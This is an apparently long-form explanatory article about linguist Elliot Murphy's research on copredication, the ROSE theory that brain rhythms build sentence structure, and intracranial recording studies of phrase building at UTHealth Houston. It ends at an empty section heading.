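# Elliot Murphy: from linguistics at University College London to brain research on language at UTHealth Houston

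## Training at University College London and the thesis on copredication

Elliot Murphy is a British linguist and neuroscientist who studies how the brain combines words into sentences. He works in the neurosurgery department of UTHealth Houston, a University of Texas health science centre. His central claim is that the brain builds sentences, with phrases nested inside phrases, through coordinated rhythms of neural activity. He also argues that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot build such structure.

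A neurosurgery department suits a linguist because some of its patients can take part in language research. Before operating on severe epilepsy, surgeons often place electrodes inside the skull to find where the seizures start. Patients who agree can do language tasks while researchers record from those electrodes or pass small currents through them. UTHealth Houston's *Understanding language requires communication between multiple brain regions* describes a Houston study in which participants classified ambiguous words while researchers briefly disabled parts of the brain with electrical pulses. Pulses to different regions made the task harder, and Murphy concluded that several "hubs" represent the meaning of a word. His doctorate had also been about words with more than one meaning.

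According to the author note in Everand's *Elliot Murphy*, Murphy was born in Liverpool in 1991, earned a first-class degree in English at the University of Nottingham, and then studied linguistics as a postgraduate at University College London (UCL). The Wikipedia article *Elliot Murphy* lists two master's degrees from UCL and a doctorate in 2021. Outside linguistics, he has written *Unmaking Merlin* (2014), on anarchist tendencies in English literature, and *Arms in Academia* (2020), on the political economy of the British defence industry.

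He seems to have moved to Texas before he finished the doctorate. Abbey's page for *Arms in Academia* says he lives in Houston. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, in its note for *The Oscillatory Nature of Language*, his book on brain rhythms, describes him as a research associate in the neurosurgery department. Both books came out in 2020, so if the notes date from publication, he had arrived by then. In November 2021, he still listed UCL alongside Houston in *Persistence Conditions of Institutional Entities* (Murphy, 2021). His Bluesky profile in November 2025 described him as a postdoc in the department, and the March 2026 version of his Wikipedia article described him as a researcher there.

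### Phrases inside phrases

Murphy works in generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. People constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, and there is no longest sentence, so nobody can have learned a language by memorising a list of its sentences. Generative linguists therefore think speakers have a mental system of rules that can produce an unlimited number of structured sentences, and they try to work out the rules. Their main behavioural evidence is the acceptability judgement, a speaker's rating of how natural a sentence sounds.

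The rules operate on groups of words as well as on single words. Take the phrase "English history teacher", which has two readings:

- (English (history teacher)): a teacher of history who is English
- ((English history) teacher): someone, of any nationality, who teaches the history of England

The words and their left-to-right order are the same in both. Only the grouping differs, and linguists call this grouping hierarchical structure.

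In Chomsky's recent theory, a single operation, Merge, groups words into phrases. Merge takes two items, *a* and *b*, and forms the set {*a*, *b*}. That set is also an item, so Merge can apply again, without limit. When "English history teacher" means an English person who teaches history, Merge first forms {history, teacher} and then {English, {history, teacher}}. When it means a teacher of England's past, Merge first forms {English, history} and then {{English, history}, teacher}.

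Merge has two mathematical properties that matter for Murphy's later work on the brain. It is commutative, meaning that {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *a*} are the same set, and left-to-right order enters only when a speaker pronounces the words. It is also non-associative, meaning that grouping matters. In addition, (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4), but with Merge, {*a*, {*b*, *c*}} and {{*a*, *b*}, *c*} are different objects, as in the example of the two teachers. Any theory of how neurons handle syntax must therefore explain how the brain keeps track of what combined with what.

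The two teachers also illustrate compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It is easiest to apply when each word has one meaning in the sentence, but Murphy's thesis concerns nouns that seem to have two at once.

### One noun, two kinds of thing

Copredication is applying to one noun two predicates that call for different kinds of thing. In "Lunch was delicious but took forever", "delicious" describes food, but only an event can take forever. "Lunch" occurs just once, yet nobody who hears the sentence stops to ask whether the speaker means the food or the event. An earlier UCL thesis, Gotham's *Copredication, quantification and individuation* (2014), dealt with a nearly identical sentence. Murphy later used copredication in tests of AI models.

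Ordinary ambiguous words cannot be used this way. "Pupil" can mean a schoolchild or the opening in the eye, but "The pupil was dilated and late for class" works only as a joke. The two senses of "pupil" are not related in the way the two senses of "lunch" are.

Copredication is awkward for the view that a noun names one kind of thing. On that view, "Lunch was delicious" is true when the thing that "lunch" names is delicious. But a lunch can also be two hours long, and it is hard to say what single thing is both edible and two hours long. In *Acquiring the Impossible*, a study of how copredication develops, Murphy (2017) discussed the sentence "He paid the bill and threw it away". One pays a sum of money and throws away a sheet of paper, and Murphy called the combination "impossible" because no physical object could correspond to it.

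Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the problem copredication poses, and Löhr and Michel (2022) illustrate the options with the word "book" in *Copredication in Context*. David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor hold that a book is an object that can literally be both heavy and informative. Gotham takes the noun to refer to a complex object consisting of the volume and its contents. Chomsky and the philosopher Paul Pietroski reject the assumption that words refer to things, and Murphy has written in support of that position. Collins (2023) treats copredication as a kind of illusion in which speakers do not notice that the sentences lack coherent truth conditions, because the sentences are grammatical and a sensible message is easy to construct.

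### The simpler sense first

Murphy asked a more psychological question, which was why some copredications sound natural and others odd, even when they contain the same noun and the same two predicates. The philosopher Nicholas Asher had pointed out that "The city has 500,000 inhabitants and outlawed smoking in bars last year" sounds better than "The city outlawed smoking in bars last year and has 500,000 inhabitants". If "city" makes both senses available, the order of the predicates should not matter.

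Murphy's answer is a bias in parsing, the process of assigning structure and meaning to words as they arrive. Under this bias, which he calls Incremental Semantic Complexity, a sentence is easier to process when the semantically simpler predicate comes first. He measures the complexity of a sense by the number of basic knowledge systems it draws on, such as our grasp of shapes, places or other people's intentions. Understanding a newspaper as a physical object requires little beyond geometry, since it is flat and smooth, while understanding it as an institution requires social reasoning about people who work towards a common end. He ranks four common senses from simple to complex: physical object, information, event, institution.

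The first experiments appeared in Murphy (2019), *Acceptability properties of abstract senses in copredication*. Participants rated English sentences containing nouns like "book", "lunch" and "city". An initial experiment found no difference in acceptability between sentences with and without copredication, so combining two senses does not by itself make a sentence sound worse. Another experiment varied the order of the adjectives in sentences such as "John said that the folded and educational newspaper was on the shelf". "Folded" applies to the paper copy, the simplest sense on Murphy's scale, and "educational" applies to the information printed on it, the next simplest. Participants strongly preferred sentences with the concrete adjective first over those with the order reversed, as in "the educational and folded newspaper".

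The cause of the preference is less clear. Murphy suggests that it is priming, with the simple sense of a noun making its complex sense easier to reach more than the reverse. In the newspaper sentence, however, both adjectives come before the noun, so the reader meets "folded" and "educational" before knowing what they describe. Either the priming occurs between the meanings of the adjectives, or the effect begins only when the reader reaches "newspaper". Murphy also leaves open whether the good order helps the reader or the bad order hinders them.

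Murphy also had to rule out simpler explanations. People may be used to hearing certain adjectives together, or one sense of a noun may be much more common than the other. He therefore ran norming studies, which measure such properties of the test materials separately. They covered how frequent each sense is, how the adjectives coordinate, how often they occur together and how closely the senses are related.

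In the thesis, Murphy tested the frequency explanation with acceptability data from English and Italian. Readers might just prefer to start with a word's more common sense, which linguists call its dominant sense. If so, they should show the opposite preference for nouns whose complex sense is dominant. Murphy found that the preference followed complexity rather than dominance, and that it held across different types of noun. The Italian data matter because a preference found only in English might just be a habit of English phrasing.

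In the thesis experiments, Murphy also tested coherence, meaning how well the two predicates fit together as parts of one message. The bad version of the city sentence improves if the speaker says that the city outlawed smoking in bars and has 500,000 *smokers*. The order of senses is the same, but the predicates now share a topic. A causal link can also help, as when a newspaper "was sued" and "was deeply offensive". Murphy found initial evidence that coherence affects acceptability when the predicates are complex but not when they are simple. This makes single examples hard to interpret, since a pair such as Asher's can differ in coherence as well as in order.

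People rate a sentence after it is over, when they have had time to reflect, so Murphy also measured how people process copredications in real time and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. These results reproduced the pattern in the ratings, which is a good reason to think the order effect arises during comprehension. They are weaker evidence that complexity causes the effect, because one would also expect a brain response if the worse order were merely surprising.

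### A rival account based on expectation

In 2022, the philosophers Löhr and Michel proposed an account based on surprise. They work within predictive processing, a framework in which the brain constantly predicts its input and adjusts its model of the world to reduce its prediction errors. They cite the N400, an electrical brain response that researchers observe when a word violates expectations about meaning or the world.

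In their model, a noun gives access to a hierarchy of expectations. The hierarchy for "school" has an abstract representation of a school at the top and two more specific ones below it, the school as a building and the school as an institution. Each of these specific representations leads a reader to expect certain predicates. A copredication sounds fine when one abstract representation covers both predicates, so the reader can grasp the whole scene at that level. "The school caught fire when it was celebrating 4th of July" describes one such scene, a party interrupted by a fire. "The school caught fire when it was on excursion" sounds worse because the building and the pupils are in different places, so the reader can't ignore the difference between them.

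Löhr and Michel use the same mechanism to explain the order effects differently. A reader who sees "The city outlawed" moves from the general idea of the city to its government, and does not expect a population figure next. If the sentence starts with the inhabitants, the general idea stays active and a law can follow naturally. For another of Murphy's pairs, Löhr and Michel appeal to metonymy, the use of one thing's name for something associated with it. English speakers often use a building's name for the institution inside it, so a writer can say that the White House "is being repainted" and then that it issued a statement about taxes. Speakers have no matching habit of naming a building after its institution, so the reverse order sounds odd.

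They also doubt that the complexity ranking can work in general. They point out that the concept of a school building does not seem simpler than that of a school, since one has to know what a school is to recognise a school building. They cite research suggesting that children can grasp abstract generalisations before specific examples, and that people often take in the gist of a scene before its details. At least one of the two authors also hears no difference between the good and bad versions of the city and White House sentences.

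That last admission is less damaging than it may sound, because Murphy's claim rests on ratings from groups of participants, and a group can show a reliable preference that some individuals lack. The school example is more serious because it challenges the measure of complexity itself. If the physical sense of "school" already includes the institutional one, counting knowledge systems will not put the building sense first.

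The expectation model has the opposite weakness, since it can fit almost any pattern of judgements once someone has specified the right expectations. Löhr and Michel use one explanation for "city" and another for "White House". They offer no new experiment, and they say they aim to show that alternatives are possible, not to refute Murphy. Their two explanations also do not obviously extend to the folded and educational newspaper, where neither adjective names a part of an institution and no metonymy is involved. Murphy's bias is easier to prove wrong, because it predicts the direction of the preference for any noun whose senses he can rank.

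Murphy replied in the same journal, *Cognitive Science*, in October 2022, objecting to their paper's method and concepts. Four months later, Michel and Löhr (2023) answered in *Copredication and Complexity Revisited* that his reply contained a crucial equivocation and misrepresented parts of their proposal.

Researchers have not settled on either account. Liu (2023), in *Mental simulation and language comprehension*, ties the oddness of some copredications to the perceptual scenes that people imagine as they read. Situ (2026), in *Copredication as Dynamic Frame Composition in Discourse*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, attributes the order effects to how people process discourse. To separate complexity from expectation, an experimenter would need nouns whose complex sense leads readers to expect the simple sense more strongly than the reverse, because the two accounts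 make opposite predictions for such nouns.

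## The theory that brain rhythms build sentence structure

While still a student at UCL, Murphy began a second project, on how neurons could carry out Merge, the operation that groups words into phrases. He proposes that rhythms of electrical activity do the grouping, with slow rhythms organising faster ones.

### Brain rhythms and how they couple

A neuron's readiness to fire rises and falls in cycles. When many neighbouring neurons do this together, electrodes pick up the combined signal as a wave, called a neural oscillation. Researchers sort oscillations into bands by frequency. Murphy's *The Oscillatory Nature of Language* gives the usual approximate limits: delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second, or Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 12 Hz), beta (12 to 30 Hz) and gamma (30 to 150 Hz). A delta cycle lasts between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Slow rhythms seem to synchronise distant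 parts of the brain, while gamma activates local groups of neurons.

High gamma activity is electrical power at about 70 to 150 Hz. It rises when neurons near the electrode fire more, so researchers use it as a measure of local processing. A burst of it may reflect only this increased firing rather than a regular rhythm. Murphy's theory relies on both high gamma activity and slower, more clearly rhythmic signals.

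The two kinds of signal can be related through phase-amplitude coupling, in which the strength (amplitude) of a fast rhythm depends on the point (phase) that a slow rhythm has reached in its cycle. A standard measure is the mean vector length:

MVL = | (1/*N*) × Σ *A*(*t*) · exp(*i*φ(*t*)) |

Here *N* is the number of moments sampled, *A*(*t*) is the amplitude of the fast rhythm at moment *t*, and φ(*t*) is the phase of the slow one. The formula represents each moment as an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose direction is the phase, and then takes the length of the average arrow. Suppose four moments are sampled, a quarter of a slow cycle apart. If the fast rhythm has amplitude 1 at all four, the arrows cancel and the result is 0. If the amplitudes are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 0.5.

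A high value means that the fast rhythm is consistently stronger at one part of the slow cycle. Doubling the fast rhythm's strength throughout would also double this value, so researchers compare it with values from shuffled data. Even a genuine coupling is a correlation, so it does not prove that the slow rhythm controls the fast one.

### From the 2015 paper to the 2020 book

Murphy first set out the theory in "The brain dynamics of linguistic computation", a 2015 paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*. He matched basic operations of syntax with known brain rhythms and argued that the universality of language comes from rhythms that evolution has preserved across mammals, not purely from the genome. In *The Human Oscillome* (2016), Murphy criticised researchers who separate the study of what the mind computes from the study of how the brain computes it.

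The 2020 book develops this into a model of how the brain builds phrases. Its central proposal is that the phase of delta organises the amplitude of theta. Delta stands for the category of a phrase, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, and theta for a word's bundle of features, such as plural and human for "men".

In Murphy's model, the delta waves are also travelling waves, which move across the cortex so that neurons along their path become active in turn. They cycle between the left posterior temporal cortex, above and behind the ear, and the inferior frontal cortex, which includes Broca's area. The phrase grows as one theta bundle after another locks to delta. Once the brain has stored the result, delta resets and the process can start again with that result as an input, just as Merge can apply to its own output.

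The idea has a precedent in research on vision. In 1989, Gray and Singer found that neurons responding to different features of a scene fire in synchrony when the features belong to the same object. For language, Murphy cites Brennan and Martin (2020), who found that delta–theta and delta–gamma coupling increased when a word completed a phrase, and increased further when it completed several. The model predicts this pattern, but the coupling could also result from structure that other neural processes had built.

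### The four levels of ROSE

Murphy later judged that the book's model left out the basic units of syntax and the way the brain stores finished structures. He added both in *ROSE*, which he posted as a preprint in March 2023 (Murphy, 2023) and then published in the *Journal of Neurolinguistics* (Murphy, 2024). The name stands for Representation, Operation, Structure and Encoding, the model's four levels, each with its own neural signal.

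| Level | Task | Proposed signal | Link to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Hold the basic features of words | Firing of single neurons and small groups | Spike-phase coupling: neurons fire at particular points of a local rhythm |
| Operation | Turn features into units that syntax can use | High gamma activity | Phase-amplitude coupling |
| Structure | Group units into phrases and give each phrase a category | Low-frequency synchrony and delta–theta coupling between temporal and frontal cortex | Travelling waves |
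| Encoding | Keep words and phrases in memory | Theta–gamma coupling for words, delta–theta coupling for phrases | Slow rhythms reset and alter the timing of firing at the lower levels |

The evidence is better for the two lower levels. Murphy cites Cai and colleagues (2022), who recorded single neurons in five surgical patients listening to sentences. Many neurons responded to features of words, including whether a noun named the doer of an action or its target. Keshishian and colleagues (2023) found that high gamma activity reflects speech sounds first, near the auditory cortex, and word meanings later, farther away. These studies show that the signals carry linguistic information, but they do not test the links in the last column of the table. Murphy calls the causal interactions between levels an open question.

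In ROSE, Murphy also changed his account of Merge. Phase-amplitude coupling can put features in order by placing them in successive slots within a slow cycle, but the sets that Merge forms are unordered. He now suggests that phrase building starts with simultaneous fast activity at distant sites, which is closer to an unordered set. The evidence he cites for such long-range synchrony comes from a task in which people had to hold back a response, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not that the brain uses it for language.

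The rhythms must also preserve which words combined first. *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* (2025) argues mathematically that waves could in principle do this. The paper describes ROSE but does not try to validate it.

### "Old men walk slowly"

Murphy illustrates the model with the sentence "Old men walk slowly". The phrase "old men" would pass through the four levels as follows:

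- **Representation:** Neurons that stand for features of "old" and "men" fire, such as those for age, plural and human.
- **Operation:** High gamma activity accompanies the assembly of these features into two units.
- **Structure:** Delta activity in the posterior temporal cortex couples with faster activity in the regions that hold the features, and the two units become one noun phrase.
- **Encoding:** Theta–gamma coupling keeps the two words in order, while delta–theta coupling maintains the fact that together they form a noun phrase.

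Recordings support the general idea that single neurons and high gamma activity respond to features of words. The Structure and Encoding steps are hypotheses, and so is the claim that each step drives the next.

The rest of the sentence can be used to test them. Theta–gamma coupling should strengthen at both "walk" and "slowly", because each adds a word to memory. Delta–theta coupling should rise at "walk", where the noun phrase becomes part of a larger structure with a verb. It should fall back towards its earlier level at "slowly", because an adverb doesn't change the main structure. Nobody had tested this directly when Murphy published the preprint.

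Delta–theta coupling appears at both the Structure and the Encoding level, so an experimenter who finds it cannot tell from the signal alone whether the brain is building a phrase or remembering one. Murphy distinguishes the two partly by location and partly by travelling waves. A test would therefore have to track where the coupling occurs and how it moves.

### Prediction and innateness

Many neuroscientists study language through prediction. A common measure is surprisal, which is higher when a word is less probable in its context. Researchers often calculate it with a large language model. Surprisal predicts brain activity well, and ROSE must be compatible with this finding.

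In *Shadow of the (Hierarchical) Tree*, Murphy (2024) proposed that the lower levels of ROSE are tuned to statistical patterns in the sequence of words, which he calls horizontal information, while the higher levels represent phrase structure, which is vertical. He predicted that language models would help neuroscientists explain horizontal information but contribute much less to explaining vertical information.

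In *ROSE: A Universal Neural Grammar*, Murphy (2025) builds on this division by proposing that coupling between slow and fast rhythms connects the two sides. He defines the brain's language network more narrowly than researchers who define it by its response to whole sentences. His definition includes only the areas critically involved in specific jobs, such as giving phrases a category, tracking the depth of the sentence tree and linking words that depend on each other.

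The division lets Murphy accept the evidence for prediction without giving up hierarchical structure. In *Frege in the Flesh*, Murphy (2026) adds an argument from Slaats and Martin (2025) that surprisal combines the effects of syntax, word frequency and context. A match between a model's surprisal and a brain recording may therefore show only that the model and the brain are sensitive to the same regularities. This is a sound objection to inferring a shared mechanism from the match alone, but it is not evidence for the mechanism in ROSE.

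The subtitle of the 2025 paper refers to Universal Grammar, Chomsky's term for the innate basis of language. Murphy tentatively suggests that humans inherit a species-specific way of organising neural activity to build sentences, and that it matures under genetic control. The rhythms are common to mammals, so the difference in humans would have to lie in how they interact. Murphy cites work by Maris and colleagues (2016) suggesting that the human cortex has a wider range of couplings than that of other apes. That fits his proposal, but the wider range could serve many abilities besides syntax.

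Murphy has also connected syntax with a general theory of prediction in a 2024 paper, "Natural language syntax complies with the free-energy principle", written with the UCL researchers Emma Holmes and Karl Friston. Friston's principle is that living systems perceive and act in ways that keep free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on how improbable a system's sensory input is under its own model of the world.

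Murphy and his co-authors argue that syntax fits the free-energy principle because it is economical. For example, it searches no more of a structure than it needs to. In a set of preliminary examples, they measured the depth of each sentence tree and how far a compression algorithm could shorten its description. These measures predicted which operations the grammar allows. The result concerns the efficiency of syntax and does not test whether brain rhythms carry out syntactic operations. Since the principle is meant to cover living systems in general, the claim that syntax complies with it is also weak evidence for Merge over other theories of grammar.

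### Do rhythms build structure or accompany it?

Jordi Martorell reviewed the 2020 book, and Murphy lists him among five sets of critics whom ROSE is meant to answer. Among other objections, the critics question whether the theory can separate syntax from meaning, whether oscillations are just by-products of other activity, and why animals with similar rhythms lack syntax. Murphy replies to the first objection that high gamma activity carries meaning while slow rhythms carry structure. He cites experiments by Lu and colleagues (2022) in which slow brain responses followed rule-based groups of words independently of the words' meanings. On animals, he notes that each syllable of a zebra finch's song produces a separate burst of brain activity, and that slow activity does not match the song's chunks.

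*What neural oscillations can and cannot do for syntactic structure building* (Kazanina and Tavano, 2023) examined the whole family of oscillation theories. Much of the interest in these theories goes back to a 2016 experiment by Ding and colleagues. Listeners heard syllables at a steady four per second, with every two forming a phrase and every four a sentence. Their brain activity showed rhythms at the phrase and sentence rates as well as the syllable rate.

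Kazanina and Tavano argued that the timing of ordinary phrases is too variable for delta rhythms to group words during comprehension. "He" and "the man who sold my sister her first car" are both noun phrases, but the first takes a fraction of a second to say and the second takes longer than most delta cycles. Phrases also nest. The word "car" ends the noun phrase "her first car", the relative clause and the larger noun phrase at once, and it is unclear how one slow cycle could mark three endings.

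In the ROSE preprint, Murphy responds to the related objection that delta is too slow. A 3 Hz rhythm takes about 330 milliseconds per cycle, but he argues that only part of the cycle, just after its low point, does the coordinating. That leaves windows of roughly 80 to 165 milliseconds, fast enough for the known effects of combining words. *The Temporal Dynamics of the Labeling Algorithm During Natural Language Comprehension* reports that brain responses differ by phrase category from about 200 milliseconds, which is also consistent with his account, although the researchers did not measure oscillations. Murphy's response addresses speed, but he does not explain how the rhythm adjusts to phrases of very different lengths or to several phrases ending together.

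Other researchers also defended a role for oscillations. Lo, Henke and colleagues (2023), including Martorell, did so in *When linguistic dogma rejects a neuroscientific hypothesis*. Coopmans, Mai and colleagues (2023) stated their position in their title, *What oscillations can do for syntax depends on your theory of structure building*.

Part of the dispute is over whether the brain generates the rhythm or follows the rhythm of speech. In *The scope and limits of oscillations in language comprehension*, van Bree argues that passive following cannot explain syntax, because a network that only follows its input's rhythm does not compute anything. Murphy relies on rhythms that the brain generates. He also accepts that the tracking evidence is limited, citing simulations by Zhang and colleagues (2023) in which apparent tracking of phrases in natural speech came largely from pauses.

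Murphy argues that brain rhythms have causal effects, citing experiments that altered them. Riecke and colleagues (2018) applied weak currents shaped like the rhythm of speech to listeners' heads and changed how well they recognised speech. Riddle and colleagues (2020) used magnetic stimulation to show that theta helps control working memory. Neither experiment tested syntax. Murphy also repeats the neuroscientist Earl Miller's point that one could ask the same causal question about the firing of neurons, which is fair but leaves the question open for both rhythms and firing.

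An example from Murphy's book shows why disrupting a rhythm would not settle whether it builds sentence structure. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip in an old games computer, and found little more than that it had a clock and could read and write memory. Stopping the clock would stop every game, even though the clock does not contain any game's rules. Similarly, if blocking delta made people worse at understanding sentences, delta might only be providing timing. A change in how people group words, and nothing else, would be better evidence. If shifting the phase of delta switched listeners from one reading of "English history teacher" to the other, while they still recognised every word, it would be hard to argue that delta only accompanies the structure.

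The 2025 paper drew commentaries from Baggio, Trettenbrein, Shi and Uriagereka. In *Grounding the Computational Principles of Language in Neurobiology*, Trettenbrein points out that ROSE assumes the same structure-building processes whether people speak or sign, and calls for data from sign languages, tactile sign languages and a wider range of spoken languages. Sign languages would be an especially useful test because a rhythm that follows sentence structure in signing cannot be a response to the sound of speech.

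Several findings would count against ROSE. Murphy predicts that the firing of single neurons will contain no robust code for phrase boundaries or for long chains of syntactic operations, so finding a clear one would contradict him. He also predicts that spike-phase coupling will increase when syntax becomes more demanding, as it does when memory tasks become harder, but he had no evidence of this in 2023. If delta–theta coupling changed in the same way at "walk" and "slowly", that would be evidence against his account of memory for phrases.

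The predictions about coupling are easier to defend against contrary results than the one about single neurons. Murphy does not treat the frequency bands as fixed, and he leaves open whether delta affects the strength or the phase of theta in a given operation. If one form of coupling failed to appear, he could propose another. He considers recordings from inside the skull the most direct way to test the model, since they can capture both the firing of single neurons and the slower rhythms around them.

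## Recording language inside the brain at UTHealth Houston

In Houston, Murphy studies language in the patients of Nitin Tandon, a neurosurgeon who treats epilepsy that drugs do not control. The patients do short language tasks during a hospital stay, while doctors use electrodes implanted in their brains to locate their seizures.

Most of the patients have depth electrodes, thin probes that surgeons insert with the help of a robot. Each probe is 0.8 mm wide and carries 8 to 16 metal contacts, and a patient may have up to 20 probes. Others have grids, flat sheets of contacts laid on the surface of the brain.

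### What the electrodes can show

Scalp electrodes follow rapid changes in brain activity, but the skull blurs the signal, so its source is hard to locate. MRI scanners locate activity well, but they measure changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. Electrodes inside the brain record high gamma activity, a sign of local processing, to within a few millimetres and fractions of a second. Depth electrodes also reach into the sulci, the grooves that hide much of the cortex.

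Recording shows that a region is active during a task, but the region may not be necessary for the task. To test whether it is, researchers pass a small current between two neighbouring contacts, which briefly disrupts the tissue around them. If the patient starts making mistakes, either that tissue or something connected to it contributes to the task. If nothing changes, other regions may have compensated.

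Doctors choose the positions of the electrodes for clinical reasons, so no two patients have the same coverage. Researchers pool electrode contacts from many patients on a standard map of the brain, but a result for one region may come from only two or three people. Epilepsy and the drugs for it may also change how the brain handles language. Researchers exclude contacts where seizures start and trials with epileptic spikes. In *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading* (2026), Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues cite their earlier finding that patients' brains respond to nouns and verbs much as healthy volunteers' brains do, but they accept that such studies cannot remove the problem.

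Tandon is the senior author of the four studies described here. Oscar Woolnough, also in Houston, worked on two of them and led a related study, Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023), *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading*. Peter Hagoort of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and Katrien Segaert of the University of Birmingham worked with Murphy on two studies of two-word phrases. Hagoort calls the combining of words "Unification", while Chomsky calls it "Merge".

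### Two words at a time

Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2022) studied where and when the brain combines two words into a phrase in *Minimal phrase composition revealed by intracranial recordings*. They played word pairs to 19 patients. Some pairs were real phrases, such as "red boat", and others contained a nonsense word, such as "red neub" or "zuik boat". After each pair, the patients saw a picture and pressed a button to indicate whether it matched.

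In the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove near the back of the temporal lobe, high gamma activity was stronger for real phrases about 210 to 300 milliseconds after the noun began. Nonsense words produced a stronger response at neighbouring contacts from about 300 to 700 milliseconds.

In the preprint's fuller account, Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2021) report no such high gamma difference in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. But the power of slower rhythms there, between 8 and 30 Hz, was higher just before the second word when the first was an adjective, which suggests that the region helps listeners anticipate a phrase.

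The contrast with nonsense words is an imperfect test of syntax, because a listener can treat "red neub" as a noun phrase with an unfamiliar noun. In that case Merge has applied there too, although the phrase lacks a full meaning. The preprint therefore makes direct claims only about combining meanings, but suggests that the same region also handles simple syntax.

Murphy, Rollo and colleagues (2024) studied syntax more directly in *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure are resolved earliest in posterior temporal cortex*, asking whether the brain builds phrases in the same places where it checks agreement, the match between a subject and its verb. Ten patients heard grammatical pairs such as "they run", pairs with an agreement error such as "they runs", and pairs that began with a nonsense word, such as "pob run". The researchers compared "they run" with "pob run" to isolate phrase building,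 and with "they runs" to isolate agreement.

Both comparisons showed differences in high gamma activity in posterior temporal cortex, with inferior frontal cortex following later. A few neighbouring contacts in these two areas responded to both phrase building and agreement, but most responded to only one. The study's tables give these windows for the earliest effects, counted from the start of the verb:

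| Comparison | Anterior temporal | Posterior middle temporal | Inferior frontal sulcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase building | 100–500 ms | 300–500 ms | 500–700 ms |
| Agreement errors | 100–300 ms | 100–300 ms | 300–500 ms |

The paper's title claims too much. Posterior temporal effects came before frontal ones, but anterior temporal cortex responded as early as posterior temporal cortex to agreement errors, and earlier to phrases. Few patients had good electrode coverage of both temporal and frontal cortex, so the evidence for the temporal-frontal order comes partly from comparing different patients.

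The early agreement effect is hard to explain because the verbs lasted 560 milliseconds on average and the "-s" comes at the end. A listener who hears "they runs" usually can't know anything is wrong within 300 milliseconds, unless the speaker pronounces the start of the verb slightly differently. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the earliest responses came from short verbs with a missing "-s", as in "he run". Only a quarter of the errors were of that type, or about five trials per patient.

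There were also only 20 agreement errors against 120 grammatical pairs, so some of the response may reflect surprise at a rare event. In the phrase-building comparison, the patients judged whether "they run" was acceptable, but during "pob run" they only listened for bursts of noise. Judging grammar takes more attention to how words fit together, which could itself raise activity in language areas.

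### The cortical mosaic and Broca's area

Murphy and his co-authors describe the language areas as a "cortical mosaic", meaning that small neighbouring patches of one region respond to different aspects of language. In the 2021 preprint, 39 contacts responded to phrases, 97 responded to the difference between words and nonsense words, and only three responded to both.

If the two kinds of contact were scattered independently among the 2,135 analysed, about two would respond to both by chance (39 × 97 / 2,135 ≈ 1.8). Both kinds were common in posterior temporal cortex, so we would expect more overlap than that if the same tissue handled both. The low number is some evidence of separation. But a contact that passes the statistical threshold for phrases and narrowly misses the other one counts as responding to phrases alone, so some patches may differ less than they appear to on the map.

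The largest of the four studies extended the mosaic to frontal cortex. In *The spatiotemporal dynamics of semantic integration in the human brain*, Murphy, Forseth and colleagues (2023) showed 58 patients written definitions, one word every half second. The patients named the object described aloud or answered "nonsense". The introduction gives 11,328 electrodes, while the methods section also lists 13,298 implanted contacts, of which the team analysed 9,388.

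The definitions allowed three comparisons:

- **Whether there is an answer:** "A person at the circus who makes you laugh" leads to "clown". If the last word is "commute", no common word fits.
- **Whether a definition without an answer makes sense:** Someone at a circus could conceivably make people commute, but "A place where oceans shop" is incoherent.
- **How early the answer becomes clear:** Most people can guess "snow" before the end of "It's white and falls from the sky in winter". "An object used for weighing" stays open until the last word. The team measured this by asking 80 volunteers to guess as the words appeared.

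The inferior frontal sulcus, a groove next to Broca's area, responded to all three differences, and its parts became more specialised in later time windows. When the answer could not be determined until the last word, posterior temporal cortex responded from about 250 milliseconds after that word.

The comparison between definitions with and without an answer is hard to interpret because the patients had to find a new name for each definition with an answer but said "nonsense" to all the others. Searching for a name or preparing to say it could explain some of the difference. Murphy and colleagues found that the effects followed the final word more closely than the start of speech, which helps to rule out speaking as the cause, but not the search for a name. The comparison between sensible and incoherent definitions is easier to interpret because the correct response to both was "nonsense".

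In Murphy's account, posterior temporal cortex builds the basic syntactic structure. Inferior frontal cortex then holds it in memory, puts words in order for speech or helps to interpret the result. The mosaic thus departs from the traditional view that places syntax in Broca's area. Other researchers had already proposed a similar division, and the 2024 paper cites a study of stroke patients by Fahey and colleagues (2024) that also favours posterior temporal cortex.

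The recordings add detail that can be lost in an average over many people, where a region can seem to do one job even though its patches do several. However, the evidence for a frontal mosaic comes mostly from a task about meaning, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether syntax is organised in the same way.

An independent team in Beijing has since found a partly similar pattern. In *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2016 experiment by Ding and colleagues for 20 patients who spoke Mandarin. They kept the original rates of 4 Hz for syllables, 2 Hz for phrases and 1 Hz for sentences, but played syllables, phrases and sentences in separate streams. The opening of the discussion section mistakenly swaps the syllable and sentence rates, which the methods and results give correctly.

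Slow activity followed the syllables at 29% of contacts, the phrases at 8% and the sentences at 7%. In the left superior temporal gyrus, 44% of contacts followed the phrase rate when patients heard phrases, compared with 5% in the left inferior frontal gyrus. For sentences, the figures were 31% and 18%. Some contacts followed phrases or sentences but not syllables.

These results agree with Murphy's findings that temporal cortex is heavily involved in phrases and that sites with different preferences lie within the same network. They do not show which region acts first. Activity in the right hemisphere, which Murphy's studies largely leave out, also tracked phrases and sentences. Lu and colleagues gave the patients no task, so they could not check who was paying attention.

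### Concrete words, abstract words and stimulation

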